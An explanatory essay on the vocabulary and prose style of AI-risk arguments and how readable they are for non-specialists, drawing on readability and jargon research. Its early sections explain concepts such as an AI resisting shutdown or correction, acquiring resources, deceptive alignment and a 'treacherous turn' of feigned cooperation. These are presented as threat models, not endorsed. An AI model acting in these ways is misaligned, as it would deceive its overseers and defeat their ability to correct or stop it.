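# How the jargon and prose style of AI risk arguments affect their uptake by non-specialists

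## What is the vocabulary of AI risk, and where did it come from?

Arguments about AI risk hold that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A small community of philosophers, programmers and bloggers worked out most of these arguments between about 2000 and 2015, and developed its own vocabulary and prose style in the process. The arguments now reach newspaper readers, legislators and researchers in other fields, most of whom took no part in the discussions that produced the vocabulary. How much the wording helps or hinders these readers is a separate question from whether the arguments are sound.

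### One argument, written twice

The core argument can be stated in a paragraph of ordinary English. Several companies are trying to build machines that outthink people at nearly everything. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a machine pursues what its makers intend. Whatever its goal, the machine will usually be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the goal unchanged and gains money, computers and influence. A very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting it, and it might succeed. People could then die or permanently lose control of their future.

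A member of the community might write it like this:

> Given orthogonality, capabilities won't buy you alignment, and a mesa-optimizer can be pseudo-aligned on the training distribution with basically any objective. Instrumental convergence then makes incorrigibility the default: expect goal-content integrity, resource acquisition and, if it models its overseers, a treacherous turn. With a hard takeoff we don't get a second try, so conditional on no solution to inner alignment my p(doom) is high.

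That passage is invented, but its terms and style are real. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper on AI systems that accept correction, wrote that almost all rational agents are "instrumentally motivated to preserve their preferences". The insider's version is shorter than the plain one because most of its terms stand in for a paper or an essay. Readers who don't know those works see only an assertion, without the reasoning behind it.

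Some insiders would cut much further. *KISS AI Safety*, a forum post arguing that jargon has no place in public writing, offers a four-sentence pitch: big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on machines smarter than us, nobody understands how the machines work, the evidence so far is that they "lie, cheat and manipulate", and if that stays true we lose control or die. This is very easy to follow, but it is a somewhat different argument. It omits the explanation of why a machine with almost any goal would resist correction and relies instead on the observed behaviour of existing systems.

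### Coined terms

A coined term is a word or phrase invented for a specialist idea. Newcomers can at least tell that they don't know it.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying in operation. The idea predates the name. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, opens with a sentence anybody can follow: "One might imagine that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless." Omohundro argued that they would not be, and used the word "drives" for tendencies that would be present in an advanced system unless its designers counteracted them.

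The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom kept the idea of an "AI drive" but replaced the term. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) conceded that "AI drive" was short and evocative, but objected that it suggests a psychological urge, which willpower can sometimes overcome. Nobody would say that people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, although filing taxes serves almost any goal a person might have. The same paper named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles and possible minds more or less anywhere on the graph.

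In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", which they called a neologism, for a trained model that itself searches for whatever scores highest on some internal objective. "Mesa", which the paper gives as Greek for "below", mirrors "meta". Earlier writers had used the term "optimization daemons", which Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace because of its "anthropomorphic connotations".

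The worry behind the term is that the model's internal objective may differ from the one its programmers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The programmers reward it for reaching doors, but it may learn to go to red things instead. The two objectives produce the same behavior in training and would only diverge in a different maze, such as one with blue doors and some red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call a system "pseudo-aligned" if it has learned a wrong objective that fits the training data, and they call the problem of preventing this "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want. These new terms could also be misunderstood, so the paper includes a four-part glossary and a box headed "Possible misunderstanding",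 which explains that a mesa-optimizer is not a little agent living inside the network.

Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that lets its makers correct it. Soares and colleagues set four conditions. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off; does not manipulate or deceive its programmers; tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them; and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems or modifies itself. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI, suggested the term in May 2014, though "corrigible" is an old if rare English adjective for something that people can put right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit where several of the paper's authors worked, announced Soares and colleagues' paper that October in *New paper* (2014).

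One of the oldest coinages is the title of Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", to the extent that different people's improved wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI under an earlier name, was already uneasy about ordinary words. In a "misleading terminology alert" on the first page, he wrote that "Artificial Intelligence" is inaccurate and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be better.

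Two more terms come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Soares and colleagues were using them within months. A treacherous turn is the moment when a system that has been pretending to cooperate becomes powerful enough to stop. A perverse instantiation is an outcome that satisfies a goal as literally stated but not as intended. Soares and colleagues give a harmless real example of this kind of surprise. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, and one of its solutions turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

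So at least some of this vocabulary exists because writers found the livelier word misleading. Bostrom objected to "drive", and Hubinger and colleagues to "daemon", because each word makes the reader picture a person. The replacements avoid that picture but don't give non-specialists another one.

### Borrowed words

A borrowed word is an everyday word with a specialist meaning. Here the reader has no warning, because nothing on the page looks unfamiliar.

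The first prominent term was "Friendly", which Yudkowsky used in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for an AI with benevolent goals. Only the capital letter marked the technical sense. "Alignment" has since replaced it. The word means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and it also names the research field that studies how to do this. Soares and Yudkowsky say that the corrigibility paper introduced the phrase "AI alignment problem". The paper certainly uses "aligned" in this sense, describing the desired system as "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations".

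"Safety" generally means preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI, but in this community it often means preventing catastrophe in particular. "Control" means keeping the ability to stop or correct a system, whether or not its goals are right. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces this concern to mid-twentieth-century control theory. "Scheming" means that a system pretends to share its trainers' goal in order to pursue a different one later. Hubinger and colleagues described this in 2019 as "deceptive alignment", which an outsider could easily mistake for a kind of alignment.

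Critics from neighbouring fields object to words of this kind more strongly than to the coinages. Bristow and colleagues point out that using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety matter for the people it harms. They also think "alignment" suggests matching two well-defined things, which ignores the question of whose goals, and which of those goals, the system should match. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that "alignment" suggests moral harmony to the public, but in technical work it usually means something narrower, such as fitting a statistical model of which answers people prefer. A developer can then benefit from the first meaning and fall back on the second when questioned. They do not claim that this has to be deliberate, only that the double meaning has foreseeable effects and that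 institutions reward it.

### Community shorthand

The remaining terms are slang. They saved time among people who talked to each other every day, and nobody designed them for anyone else.

Takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human level to superintelligence. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the community's main forum, defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades; a hard takeoff is abrupt. The first use of the term is difficult to pin down. *Better word than "singularity"*, a blog post written after Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity is Near* (2005), recommended "the takeoff" because people who studied the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs. Insiders have had trouble with the term too. Readers of the LessWrong post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* voted on replacements, including smooth and sharp, gradual and abrupt, and continuous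 and discontinuous.

Foom is the casual word for a hard takeoff, and it seems to come from an opponent of the idea, the economist Robin Hanson. A commenter on *Anti-FOOM*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, traced the earliest use to Hanson's blog post "AI Go Foom" of 19 November 2008, in which Hanson tried to summarise Yudkowsky's position during a long public debate between the two. In July 2011 a reader of LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* asked what the letters stood for, having found that participants "use the term like everyone knows what it is". Someone correctly replied that foom is not an acronym but "short hand for a hard takeoff intelligence explosion", a definition that uses two more jargon terms.

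P(doom), written in the notation of probability theory, is a person's estimate of the chance that AI brings about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The earliest known use is a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong in May 2009. The term doesn't specify which outcomes count as doom, by what date or on what assumptions. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post from January 2024, tells insiders to give an exact definition of the event when they talk to people who understand probability, and to "speak in normal language that they won't find off-putting" with everyone else. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* expresses surprise that Yudkowsky also dislikes the term, having assumed that he invented it. Yudkowsky complained that after he had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up AI arrival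 dates at parties, they found a new number to swap.

### The prose

The manner of writing is distinctive too, and a text can have all of it without containing a single coined term.

Parables are common in AI risk writing. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A gives him what he asked for but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses this gap to distinguish a decision from a volition. A genie appears shortly afterwards, with the moral "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies."

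The Fred example also contains long chains of conditionals. One sentence begins with three suppositions: that Fred would refuse to consider that the diamond might be in box B, would refuse to discuss what should happen if he were wrong, and would still be indignant on finding box A empty. A reader has to hold all three in mind before reaching the main clause, "Fred's volition on this problem is muddled."

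Writing on AI risk often uses thought experiments where other fields would use examples. To separate intelligence from humane motives, Bostrom imagines an AI whose sole purpose is to "count the grains of sand on Boracay", and another that maximises the number of paperclips. The paperclip example caught on and gave rise to the noun "paperclipper". One commenter under the *AI Go Foom* rerun wrote, "It's not CEV's fault that someone's about to make a paperclipper" (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition).

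The vocabulary also includes numerical estimates of the probability of catastrophe, known as P(doom). *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports "My inside-view P(doom) is now 42.22%", meaning the probability implied by the writer's own model, and 17.42% once everything else is taken into account. The same post says that a mistake in the earlier method had understated the risk by more than a factor of ten, which makes two decimal places hard to justify. Insiders can read such a figure as part of an ongoing discussion, but a newcomer has no way of knowing how tentative it is.

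The last habit is referring to earlier posts. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, opens with a line that begins "Previously in series: Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents", which at least tells readers that there is earlier material. Writers often assume readers know the earlier material without mentioning it, as when a commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* weighs futures that allow "CEV-guided capture of merely our galaxy". To understand that phrase, a reader needs to know Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on CEV, the idea that humanity's potential includes most of the reachable universe, and the view that a single galaxy would be a disappointment.

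Much of the literature is free of these habits. Omohundro's abstract is plain, and Bostrom's paper is ordinary academic philosophy. The habits are strongest in forum writing, but they also appear elsewhere. In *The Value Loading Problem*, a short essay for the general readers of Edge, Yudkowsky (2015) says that superintelligence matters "because that's where the utilons are", using "utilons" to mean units of value.

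### From mailing lists to the Senate

The earliest of these discussions took place by email. In September 1998, members of the Extropians list, a group of technological optimists, argued over whether humans could ever understand their superintelligent successors. In June 2004, Yudkowsky explained on another list, SL4, how an AI might carry out the collective volition of humankind. The discussion then moved to blogs. Thousands of people followed the 2008 Hanson debate on Overcoming Bias, and the community later preserved its vocabulary on LessWrong through reference entries and scheduled re-readings of old posts.

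Academic publication continued throughout this period. Omohundro spoke at a small conference on general AI in 2008, Bostrom's paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, and the corrigibility paper was presented at a workshop at a large AI conference in January 2015. By 2019 Hubinger and colleagues were writing about neural networks and training procedures in terms a machine learning researcher would recognise. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper at ICML, one of the leading machine learning conferences, applies the word "corrigibility" to goals that "allow changes requested through designated channels". This definition is much narrower than the four conditions in the 2015 paper.

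Companies and governments have mostly taken up the borrowed words, while "mesa-optimizer" has not spread in the same way. The United States and the United Kingdom each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. Evan Hubinger, first author of the mesa-optimizer paper, now leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 Hubinger publicly backed a colleague who had resigned in protest, and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The colleague's post drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect". Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would board a plane on those odds. Also that September, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening a briefing for fellow senators.

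### What it means to take up an argument

A reader's uptake of an argument consists of understanding it, believing it, being able to repeat it, and acting on it.

People can understand an argument, repeat its terms, believe it and act on it in almost any combination. Hanson understood Yudkowsky's case well enough to publish a summary of it, and went on disputing it for weeks. One of his late contributions to their debate, which MIRI published as a book in 2013, is titled "What Core Argument?" Another person can follow every step, agree with the conclusion and do nothing. The reader who asked about foom in 2011 could already have repeated the word in conversation without knowing what it meant. Somebody who saw Hubinger's 10% in the news might believe it, lie awake over it and write to a senator, and still be unable to say why a machine would resist being switched off.

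A comprehension test doesn't measure whether a text persuades its readers, and public worry can rise even if nobody has followed the reasoning.

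## How hard is this writing to read, and can that be measured?

Understanding seems to be the easiest part of uptake to measure. Researchers can question people about a text they have read, or compute a difficulty score from the text alone. Scores are popular because computing them takes almost no effort, but the usual ones are a poor measure of how hard the vocabulary of AI risk is.

### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

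A readability formula scores a text's difficulty from surface features such as sentence length and syllables per word. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level. Ruohonen (2021), in *Assessing the Readability of Policy Documents on the Digital Single Market*, gives it as:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, where 12 is the end of high school and 16 is the end of a college degree.

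Take a sentence that an insider might write: "A hard takeoff leaves no time to box it." To box an AI is to confine it, for example on a computer with no internet connection. The sentence has 9 words and 10 syllables, so its grade is

0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × (10 ÷ 9) − 15.59 = 3.51 + 13.11 − 15.59 ≈ 1.0

A plain version would be "If an AI system improves very quickly, nobody will have time to confine it." This has 14 words and 22 syllables:

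0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × (22 ÷ 14) − 15.59 = 5.46 + 18.54 − 15.59 ≈ 8.4

By this measure, the insider's sentence is at a first-grade reading level and the plain one is at an eighth-grade level, but most adults would find the insider's sentence harder. "Takeoff" and "box" are short words that everybody knows in some other sense, and the formula doesn't measure meaning. Even a small improvement can worsen the score. Changing "box" to the clearer "contain" adds one syllable and raises the grade from 1.0 to 2.3.

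The formula sometimes rates this vocabulary correctly. The invented insider paragraph that begins "Given orthogonality, capabilities won't buy you alignment" scores about 17, and the plain-English paragraph making the same argument scores about 10. Nearly all of the gap comes from word length, because "incorrigibility" has seven syllables and "mesa-optimizer" has six. Long coined terms raise the score, while slang and shorter borrowed words barely affect it, so a writer who revised by the score alone would cut "instrumental convergence" and leave "foom".

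### Formulas against people's judgement

Two studies from 2025 checked the formulas against human ratings. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) tested eight formulas on 60 summaries of scientific papers that people had rated for reading ease from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very high). Flesch-Kincaid, the most common measure in the research on plain-language summaries that the paper surveyed, had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect. That accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ratings. Six of the eight formulas had correlations below 0.3, including one that was slightly negative.

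One of their examples is a summary about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, but most of the formulas put it at college level or higher. The name of the disease is long and technical, but the summary explains it as "a very serious lung disease". The formulas don't measure whether a term is explained, and an explanation can even worsen the score by making the sentence longer. The takeoff example shows the opposite problem, because a short term doesn't worsen the score even when it is left unexplained.

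Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) used five collections of texts in *Readability Reconsidered*, including one of 897 explanations that GPT-4 wrote in answer to "why" questions. Three people sorted each explanation into elementary, high school or graduate level, and the majority decided. They also wrote down their reasons, which two of the researchers classified for 90 of the explanations. Wording was the most common reason, as in "Words like adherence are too advanced for elementary school". But people also cited things that syllable counts don't measure. They pointed to examples and analogies when they judged a text elementary, and to the background knowledge it required when they placed it higher.

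The table compares some of the measures. It gives Pearson correlations for the 60 summaries, but for the five collections it gives Kendall correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree. The two columns are therefore not comparable. The table leaves out the sign where a scale runs backwards.

| Measure | 60 summaries | Five collections, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
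| Coleman-Liau (letters and sentences) | 0.36 | 0.30 to 0.54 |
| Dale-Chall (unfamiliar words and sentence length) | 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.52 |
| Language models asked to judge | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.73 |

Asking a language model how hard a text is to read worked best in both studies. Among the traditional measures in *Readability Reconsidered*, a count of difficult words had the best average rank, ahead of every formula with fitted constants.

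None of this tests comprehension, though. The 60 ratings record how easy the summaries felt to read, which psychologists call processing fluency, rather than how well readers understood them. In two of the five collections, the human label is just the level the writer was aiming at. Neither study tried using language models on AI risk writing. A model's training data probably includes "mesa-optimizer" many times, so the model may underestimate how strange the term looks to a newcomer.

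The old readability formulas still have some use. Warburton and Brookes (2025), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, call Flesch-Kincaid crude, but they start from a 2011 finding that markets were calmer after the US Federal Reserve chair's testimony when the testimony had a lower grade level. Testimonies from one institution share a subject and most of their vocabulary, so sentence length is more likely to make a real difference to how hard they are to read. Using the formulas to compare a forum post with a newspaper article is much riskier.

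### Counting rare words

Since wording matters so much to readers, another approach is to look up how common each word is. Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public*, built a free online tool for this called the De-Jargonizer. They counted every word in about 250,000 articles on the BBC's websites from 2012 to 2015, more than 90 million words in total. A word that appeared over 1,000 times is common ("behavior"), one that appeared between 50 and 1,000 times is mid-frequency ("protein"), and anything rarer is jargon ("dendritic"). The tool colours the jargon red and gives the text a score:

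score = 100 − ½ × (% mid-frequency words) − (% jargon words)

A text with 10% mid-frequency words and 5% jargon would score 90.

Rakedzon and colleagues cite one estimate that readers need to know 98% of the words in a text, or all but one in fifty, to understand it accurately. They cite another, from non-native adult readers, that puts the minimum at 95%. The invented insider paragraph has 64 words, and at least five of them ("orthogonality", "mesa-optimizer", "pseudo-aligned", "incorrigibility" and "p(doom)") would be new to most outsiders. Even if those readers knew every other word, they would know only 92% of the paragraph, which is below both estimates.

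Readers probably don't understand every word the tool leaves unflagged, and here it has the same problem as the formulas. It looks up one word at a time, regardless of the sense the writer intends. "Safety", "control", "hard" and "box" are all ordinary news words. A phrase such as "treacherous turn" gets no entry of its own, and because the program splits words at hyphens, it would look up "mesa" and "optimizer" separately. It also raises some false alarms, such as classing "functionally" as jargon, although an older word list puts it among the 3,000 most common word families in English.

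Rakedzon and colleagues validated the tool by comparing it with that older list, with earlier work on lectures, and with 5,000 pairs of abstracts and lay summaries from two biology journals. As expected, the abstracts contained more jargon than the lay summaries, but even the lay summaries had more than the recommended amount. All three checks compare texts with other texts, so they support the claim that the tool finds rare words but don't show how much each rare word hinders a reader.

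### Hard words and hard sentences

To find out which features of a text make it hard to read, researchers have to change one at a time and test people on the result. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson did this for contracts in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022). The abstract, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces, describes a comparison of contracts with nine other genres of English, followed by two experiments with 184 people. According to Dinerstein, in *Understanding Lawyers*, contracts had roughly two and a half times as much rare vocabulary as the other texts, two and a half times as many centre-embedded clauses and four times as many passives.

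A centre-embedded clause interrupts another clause, so that the reader has to keep the beginning in mind while waiting for the end. Compare these two sentences:

> The lab that the state that we live in funds trained the model.

> We live in the state that funds the lab that trained the model.

The two sentences contain the same thirteen words and differ only in how their clauses are nested. Flesch-Kincaid gives both a grade of 2.2, and a word-frequency tool would also score them the same.

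In one of the experiments, people read six short contract passages, three in legalese and three in plainer versions with the same content, then answered questions about them. The researchers' department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, reports that replacing centre-embedded clauses with separate sentences helped recall and understanding the most. Replacing rare words with common ones, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped. Passive voice and passages in capitals, which people often complain about, made no difference to difficulty.

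The overall effect was moderate. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that non-lawyers recalled about 38% of the legalese and between 45% and 50% of the plain versions, a gain of 7 to 12 percentage points. The abstract and MIT's accounts rank the individual features but don't give a separate figure for each. When the researchers later tested more than 100 lawyers, they recalled about 45% of the legalese and over 50% of the plain text. Laypeople reading the plain versions therefore remembered at least as much as lawyers reading legalese, though they still forgot half or more of what they read.

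An earlier experiment by the same group, *What did I sign?*, also found that centre-embedding hurt recall more than the passive voice did. People with more reading experience understood the contracts better, but legalese reduced their understanding about as much as it did everyone else's.

The results about sentences probably carry over to AI risk. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, attributes the difficulty largely to the limits of working memory, which apply whatever the subject. Yudkowsky's sentence about Fred and the diamond strains memory in a similar way, though it is not strictly centre-embedded.

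The part about words is less certain. Contracts mostly deal with things people already understand, such as rent, payments and taxes, and "lessee" has an everyday equivalent. A plain writer would need a sentence or two to explain "mesa-optimizer", which has no such equivalent, and the reader would still have a new idea to learn. The title of the 2022 study attributes the difficulty of legal language to poor writing, not specialised concepts. In AI risk arguments, specialised concepts could easily account for much more of the difficulty.

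The contracts were also an unusual sample. The University of Texas' *Readable Contracts, part 2*, a lawyer's review of the collection, found only commercial agreements between parties with their own lawyers, and no leases or credit-card terms. The drafters were writing for other professionals. Most AI risk forum posts are also written for professionals, which is a reason to judge them differently from a press release, but that doesn't make them easier to read for an outsider who clicks on a link.

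Readers who lack the background may need a longer text. In the medical study *Beyond Readability*, researchers rewrote a doctor's visit notes so that each point connected to the next, lengthening them from 326 words to 1,219. People remembered more of the long version than of the original, with or without a dictionary. The same kind of rewriting helped much less with a document about a clinical trial, where median recall rose from 9 to 10.5 points and people made as many errors as before.

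Readers can also find a text easier without understanding it better. In *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor*, people found simplified health texts easier than the originals, but their scores rose on only some of the questions. On one true-or-false question, 78% of those who read the simplified text answered correctly, compared with 52% of those who read the original. The gap was the same 26 points before they read the texts, so the simplification is unlikely to explain it. A multiple-choice question showed a more convincing improvement, from 37% correct to 57%.

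### AI documents and their neighbours

Nobody seems to have published a systematic readability study of alignment papers, AI safety reports or companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, but these are drawn from risk management and cover what the companies commit to doing, not how easily an outsider could follow the text.

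Some people have tried to measure this informally. The forum post *Reading Level of Less Wrong* reported, to cheer readers up, that Google classed 20% of LessWrong's content as "Advanced", against 4% for the programmers' site Hacker News. A commenter then ran the same search on a creationist website and got 70%. In *The writing style here is bad*, a non-native English speaker complained that most comments on the Effective Altruism Forum "feel like academic papers" and are exhausting to read. Another non-native speaker looked at the discussion given as an example and found nothing in it too complex. Both may be right about their own experience, which is a good reason to test more readers.

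The closest thing to a reader test of AI documentation is *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), which studied model cards, short documents that describe what an AI model does and how well it performs. Most participants (six) named technical language and jargon as a key failing of every card they saw. Four said the cards needed a summary of the model's purpose, such as "this is a sentiment analysis model", which is missing information that shorter words would not supply.

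Australia requires its government agencies to publish statements for the public about how they use AI, in "clear, plain language". Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, collected 101 of them. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade was 14.16, almost the same as the 14.07 of a set of mobile app privacy policies, which were nearly nine times as long. Only about 41% of the statements defined AI.

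Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5 check the statements against the government's style guide. Only 5% passed the jargon check, and statements failed it for unexplained terms such as "human-in-the-loop". None passed the check for simple words, but that result looks too harsh, because words such as "assess" and "prepare" counted against the agencies. A researcher in responsible AI marked ten of the documents by hand and agreed with GPT-5 substantially but not completely. Other documents from the same departments did only a little better, with 14% passing the jargon check, so AI as a subject explains at most a small part of the problem.

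Grade 14 is not especially high compared with other official and professional writing. Ruohonen reports earlier findings of about grade 12 at most for local American newspapers and about 17 for psychology abstracts. The University of Texas' *Readable Contracts Part 3* reports grade 19 for its commercial contracts, with an average sentence of 42 words. Ruohonen's own sample of 201 EU laws and policy documents on digital markets scored around 30, which would be beyond a doctorate. At an average of 1.8 syllables per word, a text needs sentences of about 62 words to reach that grade. One of Ruohonen's five formulas gave a median grade of 72, so scores this high are best read as a sign of very long sentences, not as years of education.

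An AI safety report that scored 15 or 16 would therefore be fairly typical of the papers a legislator receives. Its borrowed words could still mislead the legislator, but the score doesn't measure that.

*The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* reports that scientific prose has also been getting harder to read. It lists general scientific words that belong to no particular subject, such as "endogenous" and "moreover", and calls them "science-ese". *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) finds that since the arrival of large language models, "intricate" and "pivotal" have risen further above their expected rates in AI papers than in biology, statistics or medicine, while "thus" and "hence" have declined. The change adds syllables, but few readers will struggle with "pivotal".

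Texts written for the public can still score as hard to read. *Jargon and Readability in Plain Language Summaries of Health Research* applied an older Flesch formula to 1,241 summaries written to explain medical research to the public. The formula rated 84% of them "difficult" or "very difficult", and only 35 reached "plain English" or better.

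## Why do specialists write this way, and why do they misjudge their readers?

Jargon survives partly because people who discuss the same ideas every day need short names for them. As a side effect, outsiders find them hard to understand. But people also use jargon to impress, and even specialists who don't want to impress anyone tend to overestimate what their readers know.

### What coined terms are good for

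Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026), in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, measured how much time shorthand can save. They put 465 people into 93 online teams of five and gave each person a set of abstract shapes. Each team used text chat to work out which shape all five members had. In the first round, a typical team took about nine minutes and sent about 100 messages, including descriptions like "rabbit looking ears on top of a square head". By the fifteenth round, it took just over a minute and sent 35 messages, mostly bare labels such as "bunny" and "kneeler".

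Practice at the game probably accounts for some of the speed-up, and only about one team in five played all fifteen rounds. Reagans and colleagues also found that teams with more compressed messages were more accurate, but only while their shared language was still poorly developed. They didn't assign teams to use more or less shorthand, so this is a correlation. The labels were also no use outside the team, since the shape that some teams called "angel" was "mouse" or "triangle" to others.

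AI risk terms save words in the same way. "Mesa-optimizer" replaces a fourteen-word definition, and "corrigibility" stands for four separate conditions. But the players in the game could all see the shapes, so a label couldn't introduce a false claim without their noticing. "Treacherous turn" contains a prediction about what a deceptive system would do once it was strong enough, and people who use the phrase every day can easily forget that it is only a prediction.

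A coined term also avoids the associations of everyday words, which is why Bostrom dropped "drive" and Hubinger and colleagues dropped "daemon". And it gives later researchers something fixed to build on. *Corrigibility Transformation* could adopt a narrower definition of corrigibility in 2026 because Soares and colleagues had set out a broader one under the same name. Researchers can also find the relevant papers by searching for "corrigibility", without the robotics manuals and newspaper editorials that a search for "keeping AI under control" would turn up.

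These benefits depend on readers already knowing the term or seeing it often enough to make learning it worthwhile. A newspaper reader who will see "mesa-optimizer" once is better off with the fourteen-word version.

### Membership, status and authority

Jargon also marks who belongs to a group. Reagans and colleagues point out that few things identify outsiders as clearly as being unable to join the conversation, whether or not they are trying to join the group. Jargon can give insiders power, too. Reagans and colleagues cite the sociologist Michel Crozier's example of technicians who had influence over everyone else because only they could repair the machines.

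This may not describe the AI risk community well. A group that wanted to guard its knowledge would be unlikely to publish free reference entries on its own vocabulary, as LessWrong does, and the reader who asked about foom in 2011 got an answer. Isolation may be a better explanation. Reagans and colleagues cite experiments in which poorly connected groups each settled on their own words, which then made wider coordination harder. They add that the same separation helps groups explore new ideas. Some private vocabulary may have been a side effect of working on a subject that few other people were discussing.

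Insecurity is another possible motive. Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky tested it in nine studies published in 2020, which Columbia Business School summarises. Two of the studies covered the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses, where students at lower-ranked universities used more complex language and more acronyms. Students at different universities may also write about different topics, so the researchers also ran four experiments with 1,500 people.

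Warren (2020), in *People use jargon to make up for their low standing*, describes one of the experiments, in which MBA students entered a competition to pitch a start-up and chose between two versions of the pitch. One version used phrases like "obtain a first mover advantage", and the other used plain equivalents like "become one of the first companies to". Among students who believed their rivals were recent graduates with companies of their own, 41% chose the jargon, compared with 29% of those who believed they were competing with undergraduates.

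In another experiment, people played researchers at a conference and answered questions in an online chat. Their notes gave each technical term alongside a plain equivalent, such as "bi-pedal locomotion" and "two legged walking". Some imagined that they worked at a small community college and that others in the field looked down on them. This group used more of the technical terms than people who imagined being respected researchers at an Ivy League university.

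In three further studies, with more than 1,100 people, low-status participants reported thinking more about how the audience would judge them, which could explain why they chose the jargon. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024) found a similar pattern in the titles of conference posters, where an author's university and their rank among the co-authors each predicted the amount of jargon.

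The effect was modest, at least in the MBA experiment. Most of the low-status students still chose plain English, and more than a quarter of the high-status students chose jargon even though they had much less to prove.

AI risk writers could plausibly feel this kind of insecurity, since many of the early ones were bloggers and programmers without academic posts. *KISS AI Safety* tells its readers that they don't need to show off their fluency, and admits that the "Gray Tribe", a nickname for the tech-minded subculture around these forums, is "not immune to that status dynamic". But this is one insider's impression, and Bostrom coined terms while holding a post at Oxford. Writers who mainly want to save time should use jargon with colleagues and drop it with strangers, while writers worried about their status should use it most with whoever is judging them, including strangers. Comparing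 the same people's forum posts and newspaper articles would be a reasonable first test of which motive matters more.

Long, convoluted sentences may have more to do with authority. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 200 American adults to write laws against crimes such as arson and drunk driving, and stories about people who commit them. About 48% of the sentences in the laws contained a centre-embedded clause, the kind that hurt recall most in the contract experiments, compared with 6% of those in the stories. Martínez and colleagues think these clauses work like the rhymes in a magic spell, which signal that the words are supposed to change the world and not just describe it. In a pilot study, people rhymed in 59% of their sentences when writing a spell and in 2% when writing an account of a magical event.

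A story is a poor comparison for a law because a law has to state conditions and a story doesn't. In a fairer second experiment, eighty people wrote laws and also described laws as if they were tour guides informing foreign visitors. The rate was 55% for the laws and 26% for the descriptions. Writing an official law still roughly doubled the rate, but the difference was much smaller than the eightfold gap between laws and stories.

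Martínez and colleagues also tested another explanation, that laws become convoluted because drafters keep inserting new conditions into old text. For half of the texts in the first experiment, participants wrote a simple version and then had to add details. These texts did not have significantly more centre-embedding than the texts participants wrote in one go.

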